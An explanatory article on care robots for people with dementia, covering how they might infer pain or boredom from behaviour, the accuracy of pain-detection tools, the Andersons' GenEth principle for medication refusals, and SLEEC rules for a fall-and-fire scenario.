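Kovach also developed the Serial Trial Intervention, a routine in which staff check the person's physical needs and surroundings, try to comfort them without drugs, and then try a painkiller. They consult colleagues about a psychotropic drug only after these steps. The literature review *Making decisions at the end of life when caring for a person with dementia* reports a trial that randomly assigned 125 nursing home residents to a five-step or a nine-step version. Discomfort and agitation fell in both groups, and the nine-step version worked better. Its additional steps include stopping treatments that don't work and watching for the problem to return.

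Some behaviour comes from a loss of moral understanding, but it is usually better to check for an unmet need first, because staff can often address it.

### From a behaviour to a likely cause

The robot stores its knowledge of the patient as a causal graph, a diagram in which arrows run from causes to effects. In the Halmstad version, causes lead to needs and needs lead to behaviours. For example, arthritis might lead to a need for pain relief, and that need might lead to agitation. An arrow means that changing the first thing would change the second, not just that the two tend to occur together.

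The Norwegian trial shows why this distinction matters in practice. At the start, patients in more pain were more likely to be irritable and disinhibited. Treating pain did not reduce those symptoms, but it did reduce aggression and restless movement, which had shown no link to pain at the start. A robot that assumed one thing caused another whenever the two occurred together would have expected painkillers to help with the wrong symptoms.

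Pain and behavioural and psychological symptoms may also affect each other. *Pain and neuropsychiatric symptoms in community-dwelling people living with dementia* cites a review in which treating pain reduced these symptoms, and treating the symptoms tended to reduce pain. The arrows in the Halmstad diagram go in only one direction, so it would need a separate layer for each day or week to show effects in both directions.

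People with dementia differ so much that the robot has to fit the graph to each patient. The Halmstad group says this requires interventions. For example, staff could try a softer chair or a different way of lifting, and the robot could record whether the agitation stops. The robot should not move a sore arm again just to see whether it hurts.

Next, the robot looks for problems in what the patient says or writes, perhaps in a digital diary. Sentiment analysis, which classifies language as positive or negative, picks out the emotional statements, and topic detection identifies what they are about. If a man answers "How are you?" with "I can't sleep for these knees", the robot should register a complaint and link it to his knees and his sleep. The group also suggests using facial expressions, body heat or brainwaves. These signals would matter most for people who can no longer speak, although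 few of them would want to wear the electrodes needed to record brainwaves.

The robot then chooses its questions by weighing how much an answer would help against the time it would take. Time matters partly because the patient may lose interest or feel badgered. The robot starts with open questions and asks more specific ones if it suspects a problem, dealing with urgent needs first. If it gets no answer, or the same answer again, it rephrases. It may match the patient's mood or distract her with something pleasant, but the group says it should not hide the truth.

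Over many visits, the robot also looks for change points, the dates when a pattern shifts. If a woman used to become agitated about once a week, when staff moved her, but has been agitated every day since the tenth of the month, something probably happened around that date, such as a fall or a new prescription. The robot can also test an explanation by checking whether the pattern changes after treatment starts. If her agitation continues unchanged for weeks after she starts a painkiller, either the drug isn't working or pain was not the cause.

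### A worked example

Suppose that a woman with advanced dementia has become restless. All the probabilities in this example are invented. From her history, the robot gives pain a probability of 0.3 and boredom a probability of 0.7, assuming for simplicity that exactly one of them is the cause. A carer then moves her from her bed to a chair, and she becomes agitated. The probability of agitation on being moved is 0.8 if she is in pain and 0.2 if she is bored. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives:

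P(pain | agitation) = (0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 0.24 / 0.38 ≈ 0.63

Among 100 women like her, 24 who are in pain and 14 who are bored would become agitated when moved. Pain is now the more likely explanation, but a robot that always assumed pain would be wrong more than a third of the time.

At this level of doubt, the robot should ask the carer to pause as soon as the woman is safely seated, then ask a nurse to examine her and report that she became agitated during the move from bed to chair. It should not give her a painkiller or tell the nurse that she is in pain. While they wait, it can play music she likes, which will help if she is bored and do no harm if she is in pain. The nurse should still come if the music settles her, because a distraction can calm someone who is still in pain.

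The robot can also ask her once whether anything hurts, if she is calm enough to pay attention. Saravanan and colleagues recommend that an automated interview stop when the person's attention, understanding or assent is inadequate, and that nobody treat silence or refusal as evidence for or against pain. A spoken "no" may be only weak evidence against pain. If women like her say "no" half the time when they are in pain and 90% of the time when they are bored, her "no" lowers the probability of pain only from 0.63 to 0.49.

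A real patient may well be both bored and in pain. Cohen-Mansfield, Dakheel-Ali and colleagues assessed 89 nursing home residents with dementia and behaviour problems and found an average of three unmet needs per resident, with boredom and loneliness among the most common. A working robot would therefore need separate probabilities for boredom and pain. The form of the agitation may help it estimate them. Malioukis, Snead and colleagues (2026), in *Digital biomarkers for early agitation detection in dementia*, cite research by Cohen-Mansfield that links pain with verbal agitation, such as complaining or screaming, and boredom with restless movement.

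### How well machines recognise pain and distress

The Halmstad group tested very little of this. They report one demonstration, in which a two-armed robot called Baxter tried to recognise a person's emotional state by looking up their words in a simple list, and then to respond suitably. They report no trial with patients and no error rates. Other researchers have since tested several of the abilities the design needs, with mixed results.

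Relying on what patients say misses a lot of pain. Resnick, McPherson and colleagues (2026), in *Pain Assessment in Nursing Home Residents Living with Dementia*, studied 156 residents who either had some recorded pain or were receiving treatment for it. When staff asked residents about pain over the previous five days, 13% reported any. When researchers watched residents during an activity such as walking or bathing, 27% showed at least one sign of it. Some residents who reported no pain were probably comfortable because their treatment worked, but others may have forgotten their pain. Staff should have observed the 66 residents with the lowest cognitive scores for signs of pain, but did so for only 14.

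Tone of voice is also hard to interpret. In *DementiaBank-Emotion* (Jeong, Liao and colleagues, 2026), human raters labelled the emotion in recordings of 54 people with Alzheimer's disease and 54 healthy people describing a picture. Agreement was measured with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more than expected by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. For the patients, kappa was 0.09 at first, and 0.31 and 0.23 in later batches, after the raters had discussed difficult cases. The raters could not settle on an emotion for 137 of the patients' 752 utterances, compared with 9 of the healthy speakers' 740. The procedure may partly explain that gap, since five raters labelled the patients' speech and only three labelled the healthy speakers'. Even so, software trained on labels like these will reproduce the raters' uncertainty.

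The raters also gave more weight to tone than to words. One speaker said that the children in the picture were "robbing" a cookie jar, but in a flat voice, so the raters labelled the remark neutral. Laughter often covered embarrassment at not finding a word. Baxter's word list would not help in either case. The experienced raters listened for changes from each speaker's usual manner, which supports the Halmstad idea of following one patient over time.

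Faces give somewhat better information. In *SynPAIN*, Taati, Muzammil and colleagues (2025) tested a leading system for detecting pain in older faces, which compares each image with a neutral one of the same person. The test videos included 48 care home residents with severe dementia. Given one image of a resident in pain and one of a resident not in pain, the system scored the first higher about 79% of the time. But its average precision, which summarises the share of correct alarms across different alarm settings, was only 0.396, so roughly six in ten alarms would be false. That is still much better than chance, because only 12.5% of the images in the full test set showed pain.

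The same group used computer-generated faces to look for bias. The pain detector did worse on old faces than on young ones, and worse on men than on women. FaceReader, a commercial program for analysing expressions, failed to find a face in 12.4% of the images showing pain, compared with 1.2% of the neutral ones. The failure rate for Black faces in pain was 29.9%. The figures for real patients may differ, but it is worrying that the software failed more often when there was pain to detect. A robot must treat a missing reading as unknown, never as "no pain".

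Live testing has barely begun. Stopyn, Moturu and colleagues (2025), in *Real-time evaluation of an automated computer vision system to monitor pain behavior*, ran what they describe as the first live evaluation of this kind of system in a laboratory, with older people living in the community. The system worked better for women and for more intense expressions of pain. Taati and colleagues report that an evaluation in four nursing homes in Saskatchewan is under way.

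Nursing home staff used PainChek, an app for phones and tablets, for more than 2.1 million pain assessments between 2018 and 2023, according to *Pain in people with dementia is a significant contributor to increased professional caregiver burden*. The app scans the face for nine signs of pain, and a staff member fills in a checklist of 33 others. A robot with a camera could therefore supply only a small part of the score.

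Sampson, Davies and Vickerstaff (2025), in *Evaluation of the psychometric properties of PainChek in older general hospital patients*, tested the PainChek app on 63 people with dementia in two London hospitals. When patients were at rest, 85.8% of PainChek assessments were "no pain", yet with PAINAD, a short observation scale, the researchers found pain in 39.7% of the same patients. It is unclear which tool is more accurate, because most of these patients could not reliably report pain and PAINAD may also pick up other discomfort. When two people used PainChek on the same patient at rest, their assessments gave the same pain category 78.3% of the time, but kappa was only 0.15 because most patients fell into "no pain".

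The app did better after patients had moved. Kappa rose to 0.42, and the correlation between PainChek and PAINAD scores rose from 0.53 to 0.79. Sampson and colleagues conclude that PainChek is valid and reliable, and the results for total scores mostly support that conclusion. A "no pain" result for someone lying still is much less trustworthy. *The PainChek® Pain Assessment Tool* (Mak, Burack and colleagues, 2025) reports a predictive value of 75.5% for "no pain" among 103 American nursing home residents, which suggests that about one such result in four disagreed with the comparison scale. Two of the five researchers worked for PainChek.

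Sensors around the home can detect agitation without a camera. In *An interpretable machine learning tool for in-home monitoring of agitation episodes*, Bafaloukou, Schalkamp and colleagues (2025) used data from motion sensors, sleep mats, and light and temperature sensors in the homes of 63 people. Their system correctly identified 71% of the periods with agitation and 75% of those without. It assesses eight days of data at a time, so a robot could not use it to determine what happened during one transfer.

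Errors of this size would still matter in the worked example. If the robot detected agitation during the move with the same accuracy, 71% and 75%, an agitation signal would raise the probability of pain from 0.3 to only about 0.44, because some signals would be false. A robot that treated its sensor reading as a fact would estimate the probability at 0.63 and be far too confident.

Bafaloukou and colleagues reduced false alarms by sorting results into green, amber and red. Among the green and red cases, the system correctly identified about 90% of the periods without agitation, partly because it left doubtful cases in amber. This is a sensible approach for a robot if a person then looks at the amber cases.

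Their tool also shows why the Halmstad group was right to want causes as well as predictions. When the researchers raised one patient's evening bathroom temperature in the software from about 19 to 22 degrees, the estimated probability of agitation fell from 81% to 48%, but nobody had warmed the actual bathroom. The researchers acknowledge that brighter rooms at night, another warning sign in their data, might result from agitated people wandering around the house. If so, dimming the lights would not reduce the agitation, and someone might trip.

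### The cost of a missed case

A robot that misses pain leaves the person in pain and may contribute to their being given the wrong drug. *Towards person-centered pain management in dementia* cites Australian data in which 65.6% of referrals for behavioural and psychological symptoms of dementia involved pain. It also reports that people with dementia tend to receive fewer painkillers, and that their symptoms may lead to inappropriate prescriptions of antipsychotics. Bafaloukou and colleagues list pneumonia, kidney injury, blood clots and stroke among the possible harms of those drugs. Human caregivers also miss pain; in one study cited by *Systematic review of prevalence of pain among people with dementia*, they failed to report it in one in four cases where the person with dementia had reported it.

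These costs determine how sure the robot needs to be before it asks for help. If p is the probability of pain, M the harm of missing it and F the cost of an unnecessary check, the robot should call a nurse when:

p × M > (1 − p) × F

If missing the pain is nine times as bad as an unnecessary check (another invented figure), the robot should call the nurse whenever p is above 0.1. In the worked example, it should have asked for a check when the probability was still 0.3, before anyone moved the woman. The agitation makes the check more urgent and shows the nurse where to look. Giving a drug requires much more certainty because an unnecessary dose can do harm, so that decision belongs to a clinician who has examined her.

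A low threshold will produce many false alarms, and staff who receive too many may start to ignore them. Saravanan and colleagues recommend measuring this extra workload and checking whether a clinician is available to respond. When the need isn't urgent, the robot could ask the nurse to examine the woman's hips when next helping her out of bed. This saves a separate visit, and pain is easier to detect during movement.

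## When a patient refuses medication

If a robot tells a nurse that a man has refused his tablet, it goes over his head, and someone may come to press him to take it when he expected his refusal to settle the matter. If the robot tells nobody, he may be in pain by the evening. Michael Anderson, a computer scientist at the University of Hartford, and Susan Leigh Anderson, a philosopher at the University of Connecticut, have worked since the early 2000s on machines that can make this kind of choice. Their eldercare robot can accept the refusal, remind the patient later or notify a nurse. They described a first version in Scientific American in 2010, and they believe it was the first robot to choose its actions by an ethical principle.

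### Turning duties into numbers

The Andersons build on the philosopher W. D. Ross's 1930 idea of a prima facie duty, which binds unless a weightier duty overrides it in the situation. The robot has prima facie duties to prevent harm, to do good and to respect the patient's autonomy, and none of them always comes first. Philosophers in Ross's tradition give no formula for settling conflicts between duties, because they think the answer is usually obvious in the particular case. A robot lacks the intuition to see that answer, so the Andersons collect cases in which ethicists agree and use a program to find a rule that fits them.

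In *Toward ethical intelligent autonomous healthcare agents*, Anderson and Anderson describe each action as a list of numbers, one for each duty. A number is positive if the action satisfies the duty, negative if it violates the duty, and 0 if the duty is not involved. If a man refuses a tablet and will be in pain without it, notifying a nurse scores +1 for preventing harm and −1 for respecting autonomy, while not notifying scores −1 and +1. The robot subtracts the second list from the first. The harm difference is 1 − (−1) = 2, and the autonomy difference is −1 − 1 = −2. Benefit is not involved, so its difference is 0, and the case becomes (2, 0, −2) in the order harm, benefit, autonomy. The 2 means that notifying is better at preventing harm, not that it causes more harm.

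### How GenEth learns a principle

GenEth, the Andersons' program, starts with no list of duties and a rule so general that it ranks all actions equally. An ethicist enters a case, states which action is right and names the features that make it right. The program reverses each case to produce a wrong answer. It then raises the minimum differences its rule requires between actions, step by step, until the rule covers every right answer and no wrong ones. If one set of minimums can't do this, GenEth adds another set as an alternative.

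In *GENETH*, Anderson and Anderson describe how a program, GenEth, infers duties from an ethicist's judgements about medication cases. In the first case, a patient refuses a medicine and will come to harm without it. The ethicist judges that the right action is to notify someone, so GenEth infers a duty to minimise harm. In the second case, the medicine would only make the patient a little more comfortable, and the right action is to accept the refusal. GenEth first infers a duty to minimise benefit, which the ethicist rejects. Since the right action must be better in some respect, the program then prompts the ethicist for a missing feature, and the ethicist supplies respect for autonomy.

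In the third case, the medicine would make debilitating symptoms vanish, and the right answer is to notify. This contradicts the second case, which has the same numbers but a different answer. The ethicist resolves the contradiction by widening the scale for benefit, so that a large benefit produces a difference of 4 instead of 2. Resolving such contradictions is the most useful part of the method, because the ethicist has to explain why two similar refusals deserve different responses.

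The resulting principle is to notify a nurse if:

- the harm difference is at least 1; or
- the benefit difference is at least 3; or
- the harm difference is at least −1, the benefit difference is at least −3 and the autonomy difference is at least −1.

The last clause is easier to understand in reverse, as a test of whether *not* notifying the nurse is better. All the signs then change, and the clause lets the robot skip the notification if this prevents at least as much harm as notifying would, gives up no large benefit and respects the patient's wishes.

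In a fourth case, a patient doesn't respond when the robot offers a mildly useful medicine. The ethicist wants the robot to notify a nurse, which contradicts the second case, so the ethicist adds another feature, interaction. The extended principle also has the robot notify a nurse whenever the interaction difference is at least 1. This is a sensible precaution because the silence could be caused by a minor problem, such as a flat hearing-aid battery, or a serious one, such as a stroke.

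A simpler design would give each duty a fixed weight and add up the results. In *GenEth*, Anderson and Anderson (2014) cite their earlier proof that fixed weights cannot capture every relation between duties. Fixed weights would still be enough for the first three medication cases, where weights of 3 for harm, 1.5 for benefit and 2 for autonomy give the same answers. The better argument for clauses is that staff can check them, because the robot can report which clause made it call and which agreed case the clause came from. A reason such as "he refused a tablet that prevents pain" is more useful to a nurse than a total score of 2.

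### Three refusals

The first two cases below follow the Andersons' examples. The third changes one number to test what happens when the patient has dementia.

| Refusal | Harm, benefit, autonomy | Result |
|---|---|---|
| A dose that will prevent pain | (2, 0, −2) | Notify, because the harm difference is at least 1 |
| A mildly useful dose | (0, 2, −2) | Accept the refusal, because the benefit difference is below 3 and the autonomy difference is below −1 |
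| The same mildly useful dose, with the refusal given no weight because the patient has dementia | (0, 2, 0) | Notify, because all three conditions in the last clause hold |

The tablet, the patient's words and everything the robot has observed are the same in the second and third cases. The result changes only because somebody has decided that this patient's "no" doesn't count. The refusal doesn't have to lose all its weight for this to happen, since an autonomy difference of −1 also leads to notifying.

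The third case also shows a technical weakness in the principle. If the robot compares the actions in the opposite order, the numbers become (0, −2, 0), which also satisfy the last clause. The robot would call the nurse if it used the principle as a rule for when to notify, but if it used the principle to rank the two actions, they would be equal and it could choose either. The ethicist's cases always gave the patient's refusal full weight, so they did not require GenEth to rule this out.

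The robot does not assess whether a patient has the capacity to refuse medication, so the autonomy number has to come from a person or a default setting. If that number is wrong, the robot can apply its principle correctly and still respond wrongly. Suppose an overseer enters 0 because a woman's file mentions Alzheimer's disease. She may know exactly what the tablet is for and prefer some discomfort to drowsiness, but the robot will report her every time she refuses it. If the default is full weight, the robot will accept a refusal from a man who thinks the tablet is a shirt button.

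The Andersons' earlier work took more account of this problem. In *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021), Susan Anderson recalls that their original dilemma concerned a competent adult who rejects a recommended treatment. They derived the principle that a health care worker should challenge the refusal only if it is not fully autonomous and accepting it would cause some harm or a serious loss of benefit. Their original scale for autonomy ran from −2 to +2. They narrowed it to −1 to +1 for the robot because they thought its dilemma did not need the wider range. But many patients with dementia partly understand what they are refusing, so the robot does need the wider range. Someone would still have to judge where each patient falls on it.

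The damage is limited, because the autonomy number can change the result only when the dose prevents no harm and brings no large benefit. When refusing would cause pain, the robot calls the nurse even if the patient fully understands the decision. This is defensible because the nurse can still accept the refusal, so the call does not overrule the patient. For mildly useful doses, the robot should give the refusal full weight unless a clinician has assessed the patient's capacity for this decision. If the robot is wrong, the patient misses a little comfort. It should also record repeated refusals so that a clinician can find out why the patient refuses.

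A patient may also have a good reason to refuse. A woman who says "I've had it" may be right, and a robot that persuades her to take a second tablet could poison her, so it should check the dispenser before it reminds her again. If she says that the tablets make her sick, she may want the nurse to know. In that case, notifying the nurse respects her autonomy and should have a positive score for autonomy instead of −1.

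### ETHEL and the robots that followed

*Toward Ensuring Ethical Behavior from Autonomous Systems* (Anderson and Anderson, 2015) describes an imaginary robot called ETHEL, short for Ethical Eldercare Robot, in an assisted living facility. ETHEL goes round the room offering help. When a resident in distress asks for a nurse, it stops to find one. Later it tells a man that it is time for a medicine that will make him more comfortable. He is in the middle of a conversation and says he will take it later. ETHEL accepts this and goes to fetch a book for someone else.

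By the second reminder, a doctor has indicated that the man will soon be in much pain without the medicine, so another delay is more serious. When he ignores the reminder, ETHEL explains why it cannot accept a delay. He still doesn't answer, and the robot tells a nurse that he has not agreed to take the medicine, which is the most forceful step it takes. But this man is busy rather than confused, and someone with dementia who says "later" may have forgotten the tablet by the time the conversation ends. The robot shouldn't assume that such a person will remember to take it.

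The Andersons' prototype used a Nao, a small humanoid robot. An overseer entered when the dose was due, the greatest harm that missing it could cause, how many hours it would take for that harm to occur, the dose's expected benefit, and how long that benefit would take to disappear. The robot adjusted the numbers for each action as the hours passed. For example, if the harm difference rose steadily from 0 to 2 over four hours, it would reach 1 after two hours, and under the medication principle the robot would call a nurse well before the harm was at its worst.

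This is more discriminating than the University of New Hampshire's plan, in which the robot alerts a caregiver after a few unsuccessful reminders, whether the medication is a vitamin or a heart drug. But the Nao depends entirely on what the overseer enters, and a doctor's estimate for a typical patient may be wrong for a particular patient.

A later version had more to choose from. The slides for Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2017), in *Toward Ethical Autonomous Systems*, list six actions, seven duties and ten things the robot could register, including "refused medication" and "ignored warning". In one worked example, the actions score 0 on three of the duties, and on the other four they score as follows:

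| Action | Honour commitments | Maintain readiness | Good to patient | Respect autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Charge | −1 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| Remind | 1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Engage the patient | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Warn | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Notify | −1 | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| Seek a task | −1 | −1 | 1 | 0 |

The principle selects the reminder. Notifying counts as a greater loss of autonomy than warning, which reasonably represents the difference between talking about a patient and talking to him. A reminder counts as no loss, which seems right for the first reminder but would not be for the tenth. The ten inputs also include low battery and prolonged immobility, but nothing about whether the patient understood the question or seems distressed, so the robot can detect a refusal but can tell almost nothing about what kind of refusal it was.

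Anderson, Anderson and Berenz (2019) ran the approach on both a simulated and a real robot in *A Value-Driven Eldercare Robot*. No trial with patients who have dementia seems to have followed. Some newer work addresses ethics during the design process instead of building ethical reasoning into the robot. For *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025) had technology ethicists validate a list of values, then turned it into a web tool that helps researchers identify the values at stake in a robot's design. Such a tool might prompt a designer to think about refusals, but the robot would still need some way to respond when a patient refuses medication.

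### The test with five ethicists

To evaluate GenEth's principles, Anderson and Anderson gave five ethicists 28 multiple-choice questions. They called this an Ethical Turing Test, after Alan Turing's proposal for judging whether a machine is intelligent. The questions covered medication reminders, patients who reject treatment, search and rescue, and assisted driving. Of the ethicists' 140 answers, 123 (88%) matched the program's, and a majority agreed with it on every question.

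The 88% agreement overstates how well the program did. One of the five ethicists was the project's own, who agreed with the program on all 28 questions. Without that person, agreement falls to 95 out of 112, or 85%. The 88% also includes the questions GenEth learned its principles from, which were 60% of the total, and GenEth builds a principle to fit every case it learns from. Agreement on those questions shows that other ethicists share the project's starting judgments, but it doesn't show that the principles work on new cases.

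Like the chatbots in the 2024 experiment on social situations, the ethicists worked from written descriptions, with the relevant facts already selected. The Andersons suggest that they could raise the score by rewording the questions to bring out the ethical features. The test would then check the principle better, but it would be a worse guide to how a robot would do with a patient who mumbles "not now" and turns to the wall. Pontier and Hoorn (2012), in *Toward machines that behave ethically better than humans do*, compared their own moral reasoner with expert ethicists' analyses of health care cases and also found a match, but neither result shows whether a robot can perceive the relevant facts for itself.

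The ethicists disagreed most about whether a health care worker should try again to change the mind of a patient who has refused treatment. The Andersons play down this disagreement because they think an autonomous system is less likely to work in such a sensitive area, and they treat medication reminders as a separate, easier area. The first reminder may be a simple service, but a robot that reminds a patient again after he has refused is trying to change his mind, so the ethicists' disagreement applies to repeated reminders too.

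### Changing a patient's mind

The Andersons' principle helps the robot decide when to call someone, but not how hard it may press the patient before then. In *How to respond to resistiveness towards assistive technologies among persons with dementia*, the ethicist Anders Nordgren (2017) sets out a scale for human carers, with eight methods of influence ranging from mild ones to coercion. The right-hand column below applies his list to a robot offering a tablet.

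| Method | Nordgren's example | What a robot might do |
|---|---|---|
| Personalised information | Explaining at the person's own level, without baby talk | Say what the tablet is for in one short sentence |
| Rephrasing the question | "This is fine, isn't it?" | Ask again in plainer words, without suggesting the answer |
| Rational persuasion | Giving reasons for eating or having a shower | Offer one true reason, then wait |
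| Nudging | Mentioning the lovely day and the roses when suggesting a walk | Bring up the tablet when she sits down to her usual tea |
| Incentive | Ice cream after a shower | Suggest a small treat, never one she would otherwise get anyway |
| Appeal to authority | "This is doctor's orders" | Say which doctor prescribed it, without making it a command |
| Deception | Hiding crushed pills in food | Nothing |
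| Coercion | Taking someone with a fracture to hospital against their will | Nothing |

Nordgren would accept the refusal by default, since the medication may not be necessary that day. He thinks pressure can be justified when the care is essential for survival, health or hygiene, cannot wait and has no alternative. Even then, he wants professionals and close relatives to agree first that influencing the patient is in the patient's best interest, and to agree on the method. They should also consider what the patient wanted before the illness.

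Nordgren considers the first three methods fully non-controlling and suitable for people with mild dementia. Nudging also respects autonomy, though it works partly by bypassing deliberation. Incentives range from harmless offers to ones a person can hardly refuse. An appeal to a doctor's authority adds some pressure, and he would reserve it for more advanced dementia. He thinks deception and coercion are probably never justified in mild dementia. Coercion could be a last resort only in the most advanced dementia, for urgent and essential care.

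His second method is more controlling than he acknowledges. The question "You have always liked to do this, haven't you?" pushes the person to say yes, and someone who has lost track of the conversation may agree just to be polite. If a robot asks about tablets this way, the person may agree without understanding what they are agreeing to. The robot should ask a question that is as easy to answer with no as with yes.

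The list also grades each method separately and leaves out repetition. A human carer eventually gets tired or embarrassed, but a robot can repeat a polite request every five minutes for hours. A patient with memory loss may hear each request as the first and so show no growing annoyance, and a "yes" at the sixth attempt may depend only on when he was asked. The robot therefore needs a limit on attempts, and earlier refusals must still count after the patient has forgotten them. If he refuses a mildly useful dose twice, the robot should not ask again until the next dose is due. If the dose matters more, the robot should stop asking and send for someone he knows.

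Nordgren rules out deception and coercion to get a person to accept a robot, because robots are supplements and human carers offer a better alternative. He does not discuss robots that do the persuading. There is a stronger reason to pressure someone to take essential medicine than to accept a robot, but the robot still shouldn't deceive or coerce them. Force can injure someone, and robots are poor at judging pain and fear. People who know the patient and the drug should decide whether to hide medicine, partly because crushing a slow-release tablet can release the whole dose at once. Whether a robot may ever tell a patient something untrue is a wider question.

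### When ethicists disagree

A method that learns only from cases on which ethicists agree may leave out the most important ones. Ethicists readily agree that a nurse should know about a refusal that will cause severe pain, but they may disagree about a woman with moderate dementia who refuses her antidepressant every morning except Sunday, when her son visits, and who seems equally cheerful either way. If researchers drop such cases because the experts differ, the principle learned from the rest will match the experts' judgments well but offer little guidance in cases like hers.

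Two ethicists could both accept the medication principle and still disagree about whether a robot should give this woman's refusal full weight, half or none. They would appear to agree about the ethics, but robots using their weights would treat her differently.

The Andersons reply that machines should not make decisions where ethicists disagree. They repeat the point in *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), where they recommend keeping humans involved in such cases. They also say that blame for a machine's unethical behaviour should fall on its designers and builders. Adam Poulsen, who works on care robots, argues in the same paper for "limited moral freedom". A robot with this freedom would adapt its care to each patient's values, but only in situations its designers had set out beforehand.

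The Andersons also expect disagreement to be less common than critics fear, because people are more likely to agree on how machines should treat us than on how we should treat each other. When ethicists do disagree, GenEth can help show whether they see different features, give them different degrees or weigh them differently. For the woman with the antidepressant, it would show that they disagree about the autonomy number, which a clinician could investigate by talking to her.

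The reply is right as a limit on what designers should automate, but it is harder to apply once the robot is in the room, because doing nothing is also a choice. Even if ethicists disagree about whether the robot should notify someone of a refusal, it still has to either do so or not.

The robot also has to detect when a case is disputed. Alkis Gounaris and George Kosteletos, who interviewed the Andersons in 2021, asked whether a machine with a finite set of principles could recognise every situation that calls for ethical thought. Susan Anderson answered that it never has to, because it applies the principle to every action, however trivial. This is a good answer to when the robot should apply its ethics, but the principle still needs numbers as input, and it produces a result for any numbers it gets. It produced one for (0, 2, 0), although no ethicist had considered a refusal with no weight.

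The Andersons call results on untested cases provisional, so before using the principle, a robot could check whether each difference matches one in the agreed cases. If one doesn't match, the robot would refer the case to a person, though not always immediately. Calling a nurse at once would override the woman's wish to be left alone, and whether to override that wish is the question in dispute. If the dose is mildly useful, the robot could accept her refusal that morning and add the question to the list for the clinician's next visit.

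Ethicists need not be the only people who decide which principles count as agreed. Susan Anderson used to argue that ethicists with knowledge of the field should settle them. By 2021 she also accepted a role for public opinion on driverless cars, partly because people will not accept the cars without a say in how they behave. The argument applies at least as well to a robot in someone's bedroom. People with mild dementia can say how many reminders they would tolerate and which missed tablets they would want reported to a nurse.

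## When a patient has fallen and refuses help

A robot can usually accept a patient's refusal to take a mildly useful tablet. But if she has fallen and refuses help, she may have a broken hip or be bleeding inside her skull, and the robot has only minutes to respond. Researchers at the University of York and several partner universities try to decide in advance what a robot should do in such cases. They write explicit rules with lawyers, ethicists and psychologists, and use software to check the rules for faults before a robot follows them.

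*Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic and Cultural Norm Operationalisation for AI Agents* (Calinescu, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2026) uses the robot from ALMI, a project on assisted living at home, as one of its main examples. The robot is a TIAGo, a wheeled machine with one arm, intended for a user with mild cognitive and physical impairments. The paper describes two uses, which the project defined with potential users and their carers at the ACE Alzheimer Center Barcelona. The robot helps the user cook a simple pasta dish by fetching ingredients and reminding them of the steps. It also calls emergency support if it finds the user lying on the floor or if there is a fire.

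### From principles to rules

The researchers call their rules SLEEC rules, after the social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural norms they express. *From Pluralistic Normative Principles to Autonomous-Agent Rules* (Townsend, Paterson and colleagues, 2022) explains how to write them, using the example of a robot that helps people dress.

The developers list what the robot can sense and do, such as recognising speech, detecting a fall through the user's smartwatch and opening the curtains. They also work with users, carers, lawyers and ethicists to choose the principles that matter for the job. Townsend and colleagues start from W. D. Ross's duties, as the Andersons did, and add others such as autonomy and privacy.

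No sensor can detect autonomy, so the team has the robot use voice recognition to detect assent as a stand-in. This is reasonable for a dressing robot, which can stop after one sleeve and ask again. Relying on assent is riskier after a fall, when stopping may leave someone injured on the floor.

The team then writes simple rules and looks for situations in which following them would do harm. Under one rule, the robot opens the curtains when the user asks. That could expose a user who is undressed, so the team adds an exception in which the robot keeps the curtains closed and explains why. But this might upset the user, so the team adds that the robot opens them if the user is highly distressed. The process continues until nobody can usefully refine the rule further.

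The last exception depends on recognizing distress, which machines do poorly, and on knowing its cause. Suppose an undressed woman with dementia asks for the curtains to be opened and then starts crying because her knee hurts. The robot would open them, exposing her to the street without relieving her pain. Townsend and colleagues accept that rules capture only some features of a principle and that nobody can be sure of having found every exception.

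### Three rules for the ALMI robot

In a SLEEC rule, "when" introduces the event that triggers the rule, "then" gives the response, often with a time limit, and "unless" introduces an exception, which can have its own response. Calinescu and colleagues publish three of ALMI's rules. In ordinary words, they are:

- When it is mealtime, then inform the user within 10 minutes, unless the user is occupied, then remind them later.
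- When the smoke alarm sounds, then call emergency support within 2 minutes.
- When a person is on the floor, then call emergency support within 4 minutes, unless the person does not assent, then do not call emergency support within 4 minutes.

The rule "call for help unless she refuses" requires a robot to call if the patient doesn't refuse, but leaves open what it should do if she does. Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules* that "A unless B" means only "if not B, then A". A rule with an exception therefore also needs to specify what the robot should do when the exception applies.

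An exception can leave a gap even when it includes a response. The mealtime rule, for example, doesn't specify how long the robot may delay the reminder. If a man with dementia spent the whole afternoon sorting through a drawer, a robot could keep postponing his lunch reminder because he looked occupied, without breaking any of the three rules.

### When the smoke alarm sounds too

Suppose a woman falls at noon and tells the robot not to call anyone. The fall rule forbids a call until 12:04. At 12:01 a pan boils dry and the smoke alarm sounds. The smoke rule then requires a call by 12:03, so the robot has to break one of the rules.

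If the alarm sounds *s* minutes after the fall, the call is due at *s* + 2 minutes. The robot cannot keep both rules if that deadline comes before the bar ends, or at the same moment:

s + 2 ≤ 4, so s ≤ 2

The conflict arises when the alarm sounds within two minutes of the fall. Calinescu and colleagues propose shortening the bar to one minute. The condition for a conflict then becomes *s* + 2 ≤ 1, which is impossible if the alarm sounds after the fall.

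| Alarm sounds | Call due | Time left to call with a 4-minute bar | Time left to call with a 1-minute bar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute after the fall | 3 minutes after the fall | None | 2 minutes |
| 2 minutes after the fall | 4 minutes after the fall | None | 2 minutes |
| 3 minutes after the fall | 5 minutes after the fall | 1 minute | 2 minutes |
| 1½ minutes before the fall | ½ minute after the fall | None after the fall | None after the fall |

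The published rule uses the four-minute bar, but the accompanying text gives three minutes, which would limit the conflict to alarms within one minute of the fall. The one-minute bar solves the problem with either figure.

The last row of the table shows a conflict that the shorter bar does not remove. The robot has two minutes to call after the alarm sounds. If it waits and the user falls between one and two minutes after the alarm, the user may refuse help just as the call becomes urgent. The robot could avoid this by calling as soon as it hears the alarm, but the rule doesn't require that.

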